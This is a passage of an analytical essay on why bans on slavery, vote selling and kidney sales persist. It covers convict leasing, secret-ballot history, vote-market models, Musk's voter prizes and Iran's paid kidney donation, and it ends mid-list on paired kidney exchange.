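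Compensation didn't work in the United States. By 1860 Americans held nearly four million slaves, and slave prices were close to their highest ever. Kaufmann and Pape point out that peaceful abolition needed a constitutional amendment, which the slave states had more than enough votes to block. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered to help pay for gradual emancipation in the slave states that had stayed in the Union, but they refused. Slavery in the United States ended through a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and in which many slaves escaped to the Union side and fought for it. American abolition can't be explained by slavery becoming unprofitable, or by its opponents persuading those who profited from it.

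### The punishment exception

The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". Southern states soon used this exception by passing broad laws against vagrancy and other minor offences, enforcing them mainly against black people, and leasing the prisoners to mines, railways and plantations. Under this system of *convict leasing*, a company paid the state for each prisoner and could have him whipped if he worked too slowly. The company had less reason than a slave owner to keep him alive, since the state would send another. Alabama was the last state to end this system, in 1928.

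American prisons still force about 800,000 people to work, according to The New Republic's *Four States Vote to Ban Prison Labor and the “Slavery Loophole”*, which cites the American Civil Liberties Union's finding that prison workers earn an average of 52 cents an hour. Seven states pay them nothing. Defenders of compulsory prison work can fairly say that making a convict wash dishes is not the same as owning him, but that defence would not cover convict leasing, in which a private company bought control of a man and worked him for profit.

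Several states have removed the exception from their constitutions. Colorado did so in 2018 with over 66 per cent of the vote, and almost 80 per cent of Tennessee voters approved a similar change in 2022. In Louisiana, nearly 61 per cent voted that year to keep the exception. According to Ballotpedia's *Nevada Remove Slavery as Punishment for Crime from Constitution Amendment (2024)*, sixteen states still had some version of it in 2024.

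That year Nevada voted to remove its exception and California voted to keep one. California's measure used the term "involuntary servitude", while Nevada's also used the word "slavery". Jay Jordan, who led the losing campaign in California, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the word had probably alarmed voters in Nevada. He had an interest in blaming the wording, and a comparison of two states is weak evidence. But if he is right, some people who would vote against slavery will vote to allow forced labour without noticing that the two overlap.

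Changing the text may not change the practice either. CBS News' *Denver judge rules Colorado Department of Corrections violates state constitution* reports that in February 2026 a judge found Colorado was still forcing prisoners to work, more than seven years after its vote. The lawsuit took four years. Prisoners who refused to work could be isolated in a cell for more than 22 hours a day, according to Denver7's *Judge rules CDOC, Gov. Jared Polis violated Colorado Constitution*. Some people in immigration detention say they too had to work, although the exception does not apply to them because they are not being punished for a crime. Law360's *GEO Strikes Settlement Before Trial In Colo. Forced Labor Suit* reports that the prison company GEO Group settled such a claim by former detainees after 12 years.

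### Forced labour today

The latest worldwide estimate from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and its partners is for 2021. According to Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, 27.6 million people were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages on any given day that year. The estimates are based partly on surveys in 68 countries for forced labour and 75 for forced marriage. Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million* reports that the number in forced labour had risen by 2.7 million since 2016. In The Standard's *269,000 Kenyans estimated to be living in modern slavery* (2026), a campaigner says the worldwide figure is probably too low because many victims never appear in statistics.

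Forced labour is also very profitable. An ILO report, summarized by Just Style, estimates that traffickers and other criminals make close to $10,000 a year from each victim, up from an inflation-adjusted $8,269 in 2014. A former American ambassador on trafficking, quoted in The Standard, puts the total at about $236 billion a year and says those who earn it run little risk of punishment.

Most people in forced labour today are not legally owned, as a Jamaican field worker was in 1800, and their children are not born the property of an employer. The rate is also far lower than in the old slave societies. About one in eight people in the United States was a slave in 1860, while about one person in 290 worldwide was in forced labour in 2021. The coercion that remains is the kind an employer can carry out without the law's help, such as keeping a maid's passport or telling a brickmaker that he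 still owes money for his journey. The employer relies on their being too frightened or too poor to leave.

### Whether people may sell themselves

Some forced labour begins with an agreement. A worker takes a loan, promises to work until he has paid it off, and finds that the debt keeps growing. Such cases give some practical importance to the old philosophical question of whether an adult who understands the terms should be allowed to sell himself into slavery.

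John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man should not be allowed to sell himself into slavery, even though Mill thought the state should normally leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves. His reason for leaving them alone was respect for their liberty, and he took a person's free choice as evidence that the person wants what he chooses or can at least put up with it. A man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, so the sale ends the liberty that was the reason for permitting it. His consent is also evidence only of what he wants on the day of the sale. If he is still obeying orders five years later, that doesn't show that he wants to, because he can't leave.

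A good reply is that people often make choices they can't reverse, including some of the most important choices of their lives. Suppose a mother could pay for an operation to save her son's life only by selling herself. She may care more about his life than about everything she would have done with her freedom. If respecting her liberty means letting her decide what her life is for, a law that stops her does not respect it. Mill's argument seems to treat freedom as something the state should preserve for her whether or not she wants it. The philosopher Robert Nozick accepted this consequence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery.

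The reply shows that permanence alone is not enough to condemn the sale. But a slavery contract also requires force. Someone who gives away a kidney cannot get it back, but nobody has to make her do anything afterwards. If the mother changes her mind after her son recovers, someone must catch her and make her work, which is why Satz objected to the state's part in such contracts. The law can refuse to force her and still let her promise years of work in return for a loan, leaving her with an ordinary debt if she quits. Courts in many countries already treat employment this way. They may award an employer damages, but they won't order a worker back to her job. A lender who can't force her to work will lend her less, so she may be unable to pay for the operation. Supporters of the ban should admit this and consider paying for the operation some other way.

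### How well each explanation fits

Slavery is a strong case for the view that bans last because they protect something real. It harms its victims more plainly than any other trade in this comparison, and the ban on it is among the most secure in law. Parliament also kept the ban while it was expensive, so the ban did not last just because it cost little. But the harm had been just as plain for generations before anyone acted on it. It led to a ban when a well-organised minority cared enough to accept the expense and happened to hold the deciding votes. That minority acted largely out of fear that God would punish England, which is not why most people oppose slavery now.

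Disgust has probably done more to keep the ban on slavery in place than it did to bring it about. Europeans bought and sold Africans for more than three centuries without enough disgust to stop them, and campaigners had to arouse it with pamphlets and petitions. Today no serious politician would propose bringing slavery back, because any of them would know, without thinking through the arguments, how the public would react. But the disgust may attach to the name rather than the practice, which would weaken this protection. Southern legislators could rebuild much of slavery by calling it punishment, and forced labor continued in Colorado's prisons after voters had removed every exception that allowed it.

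The history of the flags supports the view that a ban works only where it is hard to break, and also shows that a ban can be made harder to break. Slave trading was easy as long as a few states sheltered it, and Britain made it hard by bribing, threatening and finally attacking them. Open slavery then became difficult almost everywhere, because a plantation owner needs courts and police who will treat people as property, so that he can mortgage his slaves, leave them to his children and get them back when they run away. An employer who locks a worker in a factory dormitory needs none of this, and the ban has been much less successful against him.

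## Votes: whether the law or the secret ballot does the work

A person who sells her vote gets money for something that probably won't change the result, and the buyer gets a vote he wanted. Tobin's graduate student could easily prove that both gain. But if enough people make the same deal, they can all end up worse off, including the sellers.

### How sellers can all lose

Suppose a town of 1,001 voters must decide by majority whether to give a contract to a developer from elsewhere. The contract would cost each voter $50 in extra taxes and bring the developer $20,000. The voters ought to refuse, because together they would lose $50,050, more than twice what the developer would gain. The developer offers $2 for each vote.

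A voter's choice matters only if the other 1,000 split 500 to 500. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie is about 2.5 per cent (the number of ways to choose 500 people from 1,000, divided by 2 to the power of 1,000). Selling her vote therefore gives her a 2.5 per cent chance of losing $50, an average loss of about $1.25. The developer is offering $2, so she sells, and so do her neighbours. He needs 501 votes and gets them for $1,002. The voters together lose about $50,000 in taxes, and even those who sold are each $48 poorer.

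Her vote is worth most under the assumption of an even split. If she expects either side to win easily, she should sell for less. She should hold out only if she knows that the developer has exactly 500 votes and everyone else will vote against him. He can avoid this problem by buying 600 votes for $1,200, so that no single refusal would change the result.

Murugesan and Tyran (2023), in *The Puzzling Practice of Paying “Cash for Votes”*, give a general version of the trap, which they take from the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky. Suppose the price of a vote is *x* and the measure harms each voter by *c* if it passes. If it passes, someone who sold has *x* − *c* and someone who refused has −*c*. If it fails, the seller has *x* and the refuser has nothing. A voter who can't change the result is therefore better off by *x* if she sells, however large *c* is. The voters could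 escape by all agreeing not to sell, and a ban has the same effect.

The economist Greg Mankiw gave a smaller example, in which the sale harms someone who took no part in it. Andy wants a public project that would cost him, Ben and Carl $3 each. Ben and Carl don't want it, so Andy pays Ben $4 for his vote, and Carl has to pay his $3 anyway. Freiman replies, following Sandel, that Carl would lose just as much if Andy had persuaded Ben, and nobody would ban persuasion. That is a good reply to Mankiw, but it doesn't answer the example of the town, because the developer would have to convince 501 people that the contract was worth $50 to them to persuade them, whereas he can buy their votes as long as each of them thinks her own vote is unlikely to matter.

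### Whether a market would help those who care most

The best argument for a vote market is that majority rule ignores how strongly people feel. Freiman imagines an election in which 50.01 per cent of voters slightly prefer one candidate and the other 49.99 per cent would emigrate if that candidate won. If the second group could buy some votes from the first, everyone might be happier with the result.

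Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, worked out what would happen if voters could buy and sell votes among themselves. They assumed that each voter was equally likely to favour either side and that strong feelings were equally common on both sides. Finding a price is difficult. If three people vote and one of them buys a second vote, she controls the result and the third vote becomes worthless. Its owner would sell it for almost nothing, but if votes cost nothing, the buyer would want more of them. The economists therefore looked for a price at which supply and demand match on average, though not every time.

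At that price, only the two voters who care most ever try to buy votes, and each wants enough for a majority, since any fewer might be wasted. Everyone else sells, so whenever votes are traded, one person decides the outcome alone.

That person cares a great deal, but the others lose their say, and their losses add up. In an electorate of 501, majority rule gives each voter her preferred result about 51.8 per cent of the time. If one voter decides alone, the other 500 get theirs only half the time. Each loses 1.8 percentage points, but together they lose about nine times what an average voter has at stake. The buyer gains about 48 percentage points, or roughly half of his own stake, so his stake must be about 20 times the average before the market does more good than harm. That ratio grows with the electorate, so majority rule always does better in a large enough one.

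The economists tested this with groups of five or nine students at the California Institute of Technology, who traded votes for two minutes before each decision. Prices started too high and fell towards the predicted level as the students gained experience. A single student gained a majority of the votes less often than the theory predicted, but still did so in 80 per cent of the late rounds in the groups of five. The total benefit to the groups closely matched the predictions.

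The students all began with the same amount of money, so a market can do badly even without rich buyers. *Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) finds that trading systematically helps the minority when everyone knows which side has the majority. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a review, concludes that vote markets are typically inefficient. It is more encouraging about systems that let a voter save votes on matters she cares little about and use them on others, which would record strong feelings without money.

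### Freiman's case and the secrecy objection

Freiman also defends legalization on grounds other than efficiency. He argues that citizens may already use their votes selfishly or even unjustly, since votes for openly racist candidates count. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop a citizen from selling her vote must explain what gives them the authority. He adds that legislators often trade votes with one another and that prosecutors almost never object.

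Satz and Sandel answer that a vote should serve the common good. Freiman asks them to imagine a state that quietly discarded every vote that didn't. He thinks many democrats would be at least uneasy with this, which suggests that the law should not block a vote just because the voter has the wrong aim. This is a strong objection to banning sales on the grounds that sellers are selfish. It is weaker against a ban that protects voters from the trap, because such a ban still lets them vote as selfishly as they like.

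In a footnote, Freiman concedes that the law can enforce a contract to vote a certain way only if someone can check the vote, so the ballot can't stay secret. He suggests that buyers and sellers could agree to give up their anonymity, as some campaign donors already must. He also suggests that a seller could hand over her blank ballot, so nobody would need to check how she voted.

Maloberti (2019), in *Markets in votes*, argues that the ban on selling votes or giving them away is valuable because it leaves voters with no credible way to show anyone what they did with theirs. A mayor who offers council jobs to his supporters can't tell who supported him, so the offer gains him little. If voters could transfer their ballots, he could give the jobs to those who handed theirs over. On this view, legal sales would strengthen *clientelism*, in which politicians trade favours for support.

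The harm would also reach people who never wanted to sell. If most workers at a factory show their employer how they voted, he will suspect that those who refuse voted against his wishes. A secret ballot protects a voter only if she can't waive it. This is a good reason to make votes fully inalienable, and it doesn't rely on disgust or on any view about what votes are for.

Another objection to vote markets, from Archer and colleagues (2019), is that no design can both prevent rule by the wealthy and deliver the benefits defenders promise. Freiman's spending limit shows why this is plausible, since a limit low enough to restrain a billionaire would also stop an ordinary citizen with very strong feelings from buying many votes.

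### From open voting to the booth

Britain banned buying and selling votes long before it made voting secret. In 1729 Parliament set a fine of £500 for bribing a voter, but candidates went on doing it for more than a century. A voter had to announce his choice in public while a clerk wrote it down, so anyone who had paid him could check that he had voted as agreed.

Neither the bribery law in force before 1883 nor the secret ballot was enough alone to stop vote-buying in British parliamentary elections. The Ballot Act of 1872 ended open voting, but bribery continued. After the general election of 1880, official inquiries found so much of it in Macclesfield and Sandwich that Parliament later abolished both towns' seats. An act of 1883 then limited what candidates could spend and made an agent account for the money. Under the act, a candidate guilty of bribery could never represent that constituency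 again. Candidates reported spending about £1.7 million in 1880 and about £1 million in 1885, although the electorate had nearly doubled.

In the United States, parties printed their own ballots, often on coloured paper, and handed them to voters outside the polling place. A party worker could follow a paid voter to the box and watch the right colour go in, according to *From Open to Secret Ballot* (Aidt and Jensen, 2015). The paper cites an 1892 estimate that 16 per cent of Connecticut voters were for sale, at prices from $2 to $20.

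The Australian colonies of Victoria and Tasmania introduced the remedy, a secret ballot, in 1856. Under the *Australian ballot*, the government prints one paper listing every candidate, hands it out only at the polling station, and lets voters mark it in private. Massachusetts adopted it in 1888, and South Carolina became the last state to do so in 1950.

Small details could defeat ballot secrecy. Germany had nominally secret voting from 1871, but some officials used narrow urns in which the ballots piled up in the order people cast them, so anyone who had noted the order in which people voted could work out who voted for whom. Germany introduced standard urns only in 1913.

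### Whether rising incomes did it first

Vote buying may have been dying out anyway. As people grow richer, a few dollars tempt them less, and those who move to cities escape the landlords and employers who used to watch them. Perhaps politicians accepted the secret ballot because votes had become too expensive to buy. If so, the secret ballot did less to end vote buying than people usually think.

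Aidt and Jensen first tested this by asking whether economic growth predicted when places adopted the secret ballot, using data from 14 countries from 1820 to 1913 and the American states from 1840 to 1950. In the countries, a large rise in income per person (one standard deviation) increased the chance of reform in a given year from 0.3 to 2.6 per cent. In the states, a similar rise in income per worker increased it from 0.21 to 0.37 per cent. Extending the vote to more people did not reliably predict reform.

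Their second test used turnout. Some people vote only because they expect to be paid, so turnout should fall when secrecy ends vote buying. It should fall less in richer places if fewer people there were still selling their votes. In American elections for governor from 1870 to 1950, the Australian ballot reduced turnout by about 5.6 percentage points on average, and the fall was smaller in states with higher incomes, more schooling and larger cities. Aidt and Jensen report a similar pattern in British constituencies around 1872.

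Illiteracy may also explain the turnout evidence. Voters had to read the new ballot, whereas a man who couldn't read had been able to drop a coloured ticket into the box. Illiteracy was more common in poor states, so turnout there might have fallen further even if nobody had been selling votes.

The timing evidence is better, but it doesn't show that the secret ballot is unnecessary. In a 2012 draft of *From Open to Secret Ballot*, Aidt and Jensen claimed that economic development had made vote buying "uneconomical". By 2015 they claimed only that development had reduced the number of votes sold and that the secret ballot had removed much of the rest. The candidates in Dodge County, Georgia, bought votes cheaply in one of the richest countries in the world. Some of those votes were absentee ballots, which voters fill in away from the polling station.

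### Where people still buy votes

Nearly every country now has both a secret ballot and a law against buying votes, but vote buying is still common in some of them. Murugesan and Tyran cite an estimate that 40 per cent of Ugandan voters received substantial sums for their votes in 2016. The average payment was a quarter of the monthly minimum wage. In a 2009 Brazilian survey, 28 per cent of voters said that someone had recently offered to buy their vote.

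Because people may lie about a crime, researchers also use *list experiments*. They show one group three harmless statements, such as "I ate fast food every week", and ask how many are true, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list plus a statement about taking money from a candidate. If the second group's average is 0.3 higher, about 30 per cent of people have probably taken money, and nobody has had to admit it. With this method, researchers found that parties had targeted more than a third of Turkish voters for vote buying in 2011, about twice the share who said so when asked directly.

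A voter can take a candidate's money and still vote as she pleases, and many do, so it is puzzling that candidates pay at all. Studies disagree about whether the payments work, and in Benin's 2011 presidential election they had little or no effect. A candidate may be afraid to stop paying while his rivals are all handing out cash. He may also hope that voters will see his gift as a promise of more help later.

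Some voters feel obliged to return a favour. In Paraguay, researchers used a game played for money to measure how strongly villagers felt this way. Brokers who bought votes there could often guess which villagers felt strongly obliged, and were more likely to offer them money.

Candidates can also pay for something they can see, such as whether a person votes at all. After New York introduced the secret ballot in 1890, parties paid some of their opponents' supporters to stay home. A party can also pay its own supporters to turn out, since it doesn't need to know how they mark their ballots.

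Field experiments suggest that voters' attitudes matter too. Before Uganda's 2016 election, a campaign against vote buying reached half a million voters in 1,427 villages. People still accepted illegal payments, and challengers offered more money in those villages. But voters with offers from several candidates felt less obliged to any of them and voted for the one they preferred, so incumbents lost votes. The campaign therefore weakened the link between payment and vote, much as a secret ballot does.

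### Small polling stations, phones and the post

A ballot can be secret in law and still be easy to trace. Italy assigns voters to polling stations by address and tells candidates how many votes they got at each. *Your vote is (no) secret!* (Caselli and Falco, 2019) shows that this undermines secrecy where a station has few voters and many candidates. If a candidate has paid ten families at one station for their votes and gets only three votes there, he knows that most of them broke their promise. Murugesan and Tyran cite research from Colombia that found more vote buying where polling stations were smaller.

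Phones make it even easier for vote buyers to check how people voted. In the Philippines, parties have reportedly lent voters phones to photograph their ballots, or given them carbon paper to copy them. Banning such photographs protects secrecy but also stops people from showing friends how they voted. In 2016 an American appeals court struck down New Hampshire's ban as a violation of free speech, partly because the state had no evidence that anyone was using the photographs to sell votes.

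Vote buying can work even when the ballot is secret, as long as voters think buyers can see how they voted. According to *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* (Ascencio and Chang, 2024), an offer can itself weaken a voter's belief that her ballot is secret. She may reason that nobody would pay for a vote he couldn't check.

Voting by post lacks the privacy of the booth, so a buyer can watch the voter fill in her ballot at home. Online voting carries a similar risk, for which Estonia has a partial remedy. Voters may vote again online, and only the last vote counts, so a buyer who watched the first vote can't be sure it will count.

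There is no sign of widespread vote buying in Switzerland, where about nine in ten voters vote by post, or in Oregon, which has held its elections almost entirely by mail for more than two decades. Postal voting is less secret than voting in a booth, so this suggests that secrecy is not the only thing preventing the trade. Both places are rich and enforce their laws fairly well, and people there are no longer used to selling votes. The secret ballot may have been necessary to end a thriving market, while the law and people's habits can keep one from returning. But a very close local election, like the one in Dodge County, could still tempt a buyer.

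### Million-dollar prizes

The American campaigns of 2024 and 2025 tested the law in cases where the secret ballot doesn't help. In October 2024, America PAC, which Elon Musk funded to help elect Donald Trump, invited registered voters in seven closely contested states to sign a petition supporting free speech and gun rights. It offered people $47 for each registered voter they persuaded to sign, and later $100 in Pennsylvania, where it also paid the signers themselves. Musk then announced that one signer a day would receive $1 million until the election.

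The federal ban on vote buying also covers paying people to register, and carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. Musk's group offered registered voters $100, and a chance of $1 million, for signing a petition, so people who hadn't registered could qualify by registering first. Musk's defenders could say that the group was paying for signatures, which is legal. The law professor Richard Hasen thought the prizes were clearly illegal, and the Justice Department reportedly warned the group that they might be.

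Philadelphia's district attorney sued, calling the scheme an illegal lottery. The group told the court that it had chosen winners who would make good spokesmen, rather than picking them by chance. The day before the election, the judge let the prizes continue.

In March 2025, before an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court, Musk wrote that he would give $1 million each to two people who had already voted, to thank them for taking the time to vote. He soon deleted the post and said the money would go to spokesmen for a petition against "activist judges". No federal candidate was on the ballot, so the federal clause did not apply, but Wisconsin has its own law against offering people anything of value to vote. The state's attorney general sued to stop the payments, but the courts declined to intervene, and Musk handed over two cheques two days before the vote. His preferred candidate lost by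 about ten percentage points.

The law seems to have had some effect, since Musk deleted the post and withdrew the offer that most plainly broke it. But the new offer differed mainly in what he said the money was for. This is leakage by renaming, as when campaigns recorded payments to voters as wages. The courts let million-dollar prizes go ahead in these two campaigns, even though election offices warn shopkeepers that a free cookie for voters could be illegal. This is partly because a court needs time to decide what a payment was for, and an election is over in weeks.

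### Which explanation fits

The vote-selling trap strengthens the view that bans last because they protect something real. The trap would exist even in a town where everyone had the same income and nobody thought votes were sacred. It also explains why sellers might support a ban on their own sales. But it was as good a reason for a ban in 1729 as in 1883, and it is as good a reason in Uganda as in Switzerland. It can therefore help explain why almost every country has the law, but not why people obey it in only some countries.

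Disgust seems less important for vote selling than for slavery. In the Philippines and Indonesia, list experiments find no more vote selling than direct surveys do, which suggests that people there aren't ashamed to admit it. Both countries ban it anyway. Shame may help to prevent vote selling where it is already rare, but a ban can remain law without it.

The view that bans last where they are hard to break explains more, though the checklist drawn from Nadelmann's work needs a seventh question. By its existing six, a ban on buying votes should fail almost everywhere, because the deal is easy to hide and needs no equipment, neither side will report it, and the politicians who make the law can gain by breaking it. The checklist leaves out whether the buyer can tell that he got what he paid for. A heroin user can, but since the introduction of the secret ballot, a vote buyer usually can't.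 The ban holds best where he has no other way to find out how the seller voted.

The law is still needed to keep voters from giving up that secrecy and to prohibit payments for things a buyer can check. In the United States, parties can look up who has registered and who has voted. The secret ballot can't stop a rich donor from paying likely supporters to register or vote, so the ban depends on a prosecutor and a judge who are willing to act before election day.

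## Kidneys: how much unmet need a ban can bear

The ban on selling kidneys has to withstand much more pressure than the ban on selling votes. A kidney buyer may die without a transplant, and he can tell whether the new kidney works, whereas a vote buyer usually can't tell whether he got what he paid for.

### How the ban began and spread

In 1983 H. Barry Jacobs, a Virginia doctor who had lost his licence after a fraud conviction, set up a company to broker kidneys. He planned to recruit sellers, some from poor countries, and charge American patients for arranging the sale. The business would have made little sense a few years earlier, because patients' bodies so often rejected kidneys from strangers. But in November 1983 the US government approved cyclosporine, a drug that made rejection much less common.

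Jacobs explained his plan at hearings chaired by Al Gore, then a congressman, and it appalled members of both parties. About a year later Congress passed the National Organ Transplant Act, under which people who buy or sell organs face up to five years in prison. Most of the act dealt with a national system for sharing organs from the dead, and hardly anyone opposed the clause against sales. Gore suggested that Congress might consider incentives, such as a tax credit for a donor's estate, if voluntary donation fell short.

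When Congress banned kidney sales in 1984, no established American business depended on them, so the country gave up almost nothing at first. Britain, by contrast, gave up a large and profitable trade when it banned the slave trade.

Other countries followed quickly, and doctors did much of the persuading. In 1985 the Transplantation Society, the international association of transplant specialists, told its members not to take part in buying or selling organs. Britain passed its ban in 1989, within months of learning that Turkish men had come to London to sell kidneys to private patients. The World Health Assembly endorsed principles against payment in 1991, and India, then a centre of the trade, passed a ban in 1994. This looks like the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, with doctors spreading the norm between countries. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) reports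 that Iran is now the only country where paying a donor is legal. A few others compensate donors for their losses. PBS's *The Case for a Kidney Marketplace* mentions limited payments in Australia and Singapore for time off work.

### The waiting list and the missing price

About 17,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney in 1990, about 65,000 at the start of 2006, and over 97,000 by July 2026. The last figure comes from the American Kidney Fund (2026), a patients' charity, which also reports that 11 people die every day while waiting, or about 4,000 a year. The death count is only a rough measure of the harm the shortage causes. Some of those patients would have died even with a transplant, and the count leaves out people who never join the list because they are too ill or their doctors don't refer them.

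Most people on the list stay alive through dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, usually several times a week. Elias and colleagues put the average wait at about four and a half years. They cite an estimate that each transplant saves $150,000 to $200,000 in medical costs, mostly for Medicare, the federal insurance programme that pays for most dialysis. The shortage therefore increases public spending as well as deaths among patients.

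The economists Becker and Elias (2007), in *Introducing Incentives in the Market for Live and Cadaveric Organ Donations*, estimated what it would cost to end the queue by paying for kidneys. Since there was no legal American price to observe, they added up what a living seller would need in order to be no worse off:

1. **The risk of death.** They put it at no more than 1 in 1,000. Studies of dangerous jobs suggest how much extra pay people want for small risks, and from these the economists took a value of $5 million per life. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is then worth $5,000.
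2. **Lost earnings.** A person earning $35,000 a year who misses four weeks of work loses about $2,700.
3. **A possible loss of health.** The seller may be less able to work or enjoy life afterwards. This accounts for most of the rest.

The total is about $15,000, though they wrote in an article reprinted by the textbook publisher Macmillan that the true figure could be anywhere from $5,000 to $25,000. O'Reilly (2008) reported in American Medical News that they expected a payment of $15,000 a kidney to raise the number of transplants by 44 per cent, to about 20,000 a year. Paying for organs would add at most about 12 per cent to the cost of transplant surgery.

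The calculation also implies that most sellers would be poor, even if nobody deceived or pressured them, which is what defenders of the ban fear. Studies of dangerous jobs show that poorer people accept less money for the same risk, and they also lose less in wages while they recover. A flat payment of $15,000 would therefore be more than enough for a cleaner but far too little for a lawyer. Conversable Economist's *What If Government Paid Kidney Donors* (2015) answers that the ban seriously harms the poor and that government payments would benefit them enormously. Kidney failure is more common among poor Americans, so they would receive many of the extra kidneys as well as supply them.

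The estimate may also have overstated how much a market would shorten the waiting list. American surgeons now transplant nearly 28,000 kidneys a year from unpaid donors, far more than the 20,000 that Becker and Elias thought a market would provide. Yet the list is one and a half times as long as it was in 2006. More people have kidney failure, and doctors accept older and sicker patients. A price high enough to clear the list in 2006 might not clear it now, though paying it would have saved many lives in between.

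### Iran's regulated payments

Iran allows payment for kidneys, although Becker and Elias wrote in a draft that no country did. Its government began to regulate and subsidize sales by living people in 1988, when the country had few dialysis machines and almost no organs from the dead. A patient with no suitable donor in the family applies to a patients' association, which finds a seller and takes no commission. The government pays for the operation and gives the seller a year's health insurance and a fixed sum, worth roughly $1,200 in the early 2000s. The patient, or a charity if the patient is poor, pays the seller an additional amount that the two sides negotiate. Foreigners may not buy from Iranians, a rule meant to keep out transplant tourists.

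Ahad Ghods, an Iranian kidney specialist, reported that this system had eliminated the country's waiting list for kidneys by 1999. If he is right, Iran did something that no country with a ban has done. Critics reply that a waiting list includes only patients whom doctors have diagnosed and referred. In the 1990s many Iranians with kidney failure, especially in rural areas, were neither on dialysis nor on any waiting list. Still, patients who reached a transplant centre could usually get a kidney within months, while Americans waited years.

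Sellers did much less well. Javaad Zargooshi, a urologist, interviewed 300 of them in the western city of Kermanshah and published the results in 2001. He found that 85 per cent would definitely not sell again if they had the choice, and 76 per cent strongly discouraged others from selling. Many had spent the money on debts and then found heavy work harder. Kermanshah is a poor city, and without a comparison group we can't tell how similar people who kept both kidneys would have fared. Some surveys in Tehran found that most sellers were satisfied. But few researchers have followed Iranian sellers for many years, and the system did little to check on their health.

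Ghods also found that 84 per cent of sellers were poor, compared with about half of recipients. Charities helped patients who could not pay, so poor people often received kidneys too. Legalization did not end illegal dealing either. In recent years people have advertised their kidneys on walls near Tehran's hospitals, hoping to get more than the official price.

### The illegal trade

Iran's experience is useful because researchers can study an open system. Elsewhere, most evidence comes from criminal cases and from sellers who are willing to talk. In 2001 Madhav Goyal and colleagues interviewed 305 people in Chennai, India, who had sold a kidney about six years earlier on average. They had received an average of $1,070. Nearly all had sold to pay off debts, but three quarters were still in debt. Their average family income had fallen by a third, and 86 per cent said their health had got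 worse.

A broker can make far more than a seller. In 2011 Levy Izhak Rosenbaum, a New York man, admitted arranging three illegal transplants for Americans, who each paid between $120,000 and $150,000, roughly eight to ten times the price Becker and Elias expected in a legal market. The sellers came from Israel and pretended to be friends or relatives of the patients, and the hospitals said they had been deceived. Rosenbaum was the first person convicted of organ trafficking under the 1984 act. The lack of earlier convictions may mean that Americans mostly obeyed the ban for 27 years or that nobody looked very hard for violations, but a large domestic trade would have been difficult to hide.

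The checklist drawn from Nadelmann's work helps explain this. A kidney sale needs a surgical team, a laboratory to match tissues, and a doctor to supervise the patient's drugs for life. These specialists are scarce and need licences, and any of them may ask who the donor is. Other items on the checklist favour the trade. Buyer and seller both want the deal, dialysis is a poor substitute for a transplant, and hospitals in some countries have made good money from foreign patients. By this checklist, we would expect the ban to hold where governments supervise hospitals well, and the trade to move to places where they don't.

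The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that illegal or paid transplants might make up 5 to 10 per cent of all kidney transplants. Patients from rich countries flew to Pakistan, the Philippines, China and other countries to buy organs. In 2008 the Transplantation Society and the International Society of Nephrology brought doctors, lawyers and ethicists from 78 countries to Istanbul. The resulting *Declaration of Istanbul* condemns organ trafficking and *transplant tourism*, which it distinguishes from lawful travel for a transplant, as when a sister flies abroad to give her brother a kidney. It calls for each country to meet its own need for organs, and it accepts repaying donors for documented expenses as legitimate.

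The declaration is not legally binding, but it gave doctors a standard to hold colleagues to, and some governments acted. Israeli insurers had been paying for transplants abroad without asking where the organs came from. Israel could not police foreign hospitals, but a 2008 law stopped insurers from paying for illegal transplants and gave registered organ donors priority if they later needed an organ themselves. The number of Israelis who had kidney transplants abroad fell from about 155 in 2006 to about 35 in 2011.

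### Whether Americans would accept payment

If most Americans found payment for kidneys intolerable, that could explain why the ban has survived a growing waiting list. Elias and colleagues tested this in late 2017 with an online survey of 2,666 people, chosen to match the US population in age, sex, race and education. Everyone first read about kidney failure, the shortage, the risks of donating and the 1984 ban. The researchers then assigned each person at random to consider one of eight alternatives. These combined three features:

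| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Form of payment | Cash, or a choice of benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers |
| Amount | $30,000 or $100,000 |
| Who pays | A public agency or the patient who gets the kidney |

Each person chose between the current system and the alternative five times, each time with a different assumed increase in transplants, from none to enough to meet the whole need. The researchers also asked half the people to judge both systems morally, for example on whether they exploited donors or were fair to patients.

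Averaged over the eight alternatives, 57 per cent favoured payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 per cent favoured it if it would meet the whole need. Each rise of 10 percentage points in transplants added only 2 or 3 points of support, because most people's answers did not depend on the number of transplants. About 46 per cent favoured payment at every level, and 21 per cent always opposed it. Only 18 per cent switched from opposing payment to favouring it when the gain was large enough.

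Support was about 15 points lower when the patient paid than when the payment was public, while the form and size of the payment made no difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 65 per cent supported public payment and 50 per cent supported private payment when neither would bring any extra transplants. Those who objected to private payment worried mainly that kidneys would not go to patients fairly. This fits Satz's worry about inequality better than the view that money corrupts a gift, since a donor gets the same money whoever pays.

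Surveys like this can mislead because respondents give up nothing by saying yes. The researchers therefore let people have money donated to a foundation that supports compensating donors, with some of their own earnings at stake. Of those who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4 per cent agreed to the donation, compared with 42.9 per cent of the others, so the firm opponents seem to have meant what they said. But reading several pages about dying patients may have made people more favourable to payment than they would be during a real campaign, when opponents would show them advertisements about poor sellers.

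The results make it hard to argue that the ban rests on near-universal disgust. They also explain why advocates of payment make slow progress by talking about lives saved. Most supporters would favor payment without that argument, and the firmest opponents would object even if payment ended the shortage.

### Exchanging kidneys without a price

Paired exchange produced more transplants without asking anyone to accept a payment. A programme usually works as follows:

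1. A patient and a willing but incompatible donor register together, and their hospital sends in their blood types, the antibodies in the patient's blood and other medical details.
2. Software compares every donor with every patient and records which transplants are medically possible.
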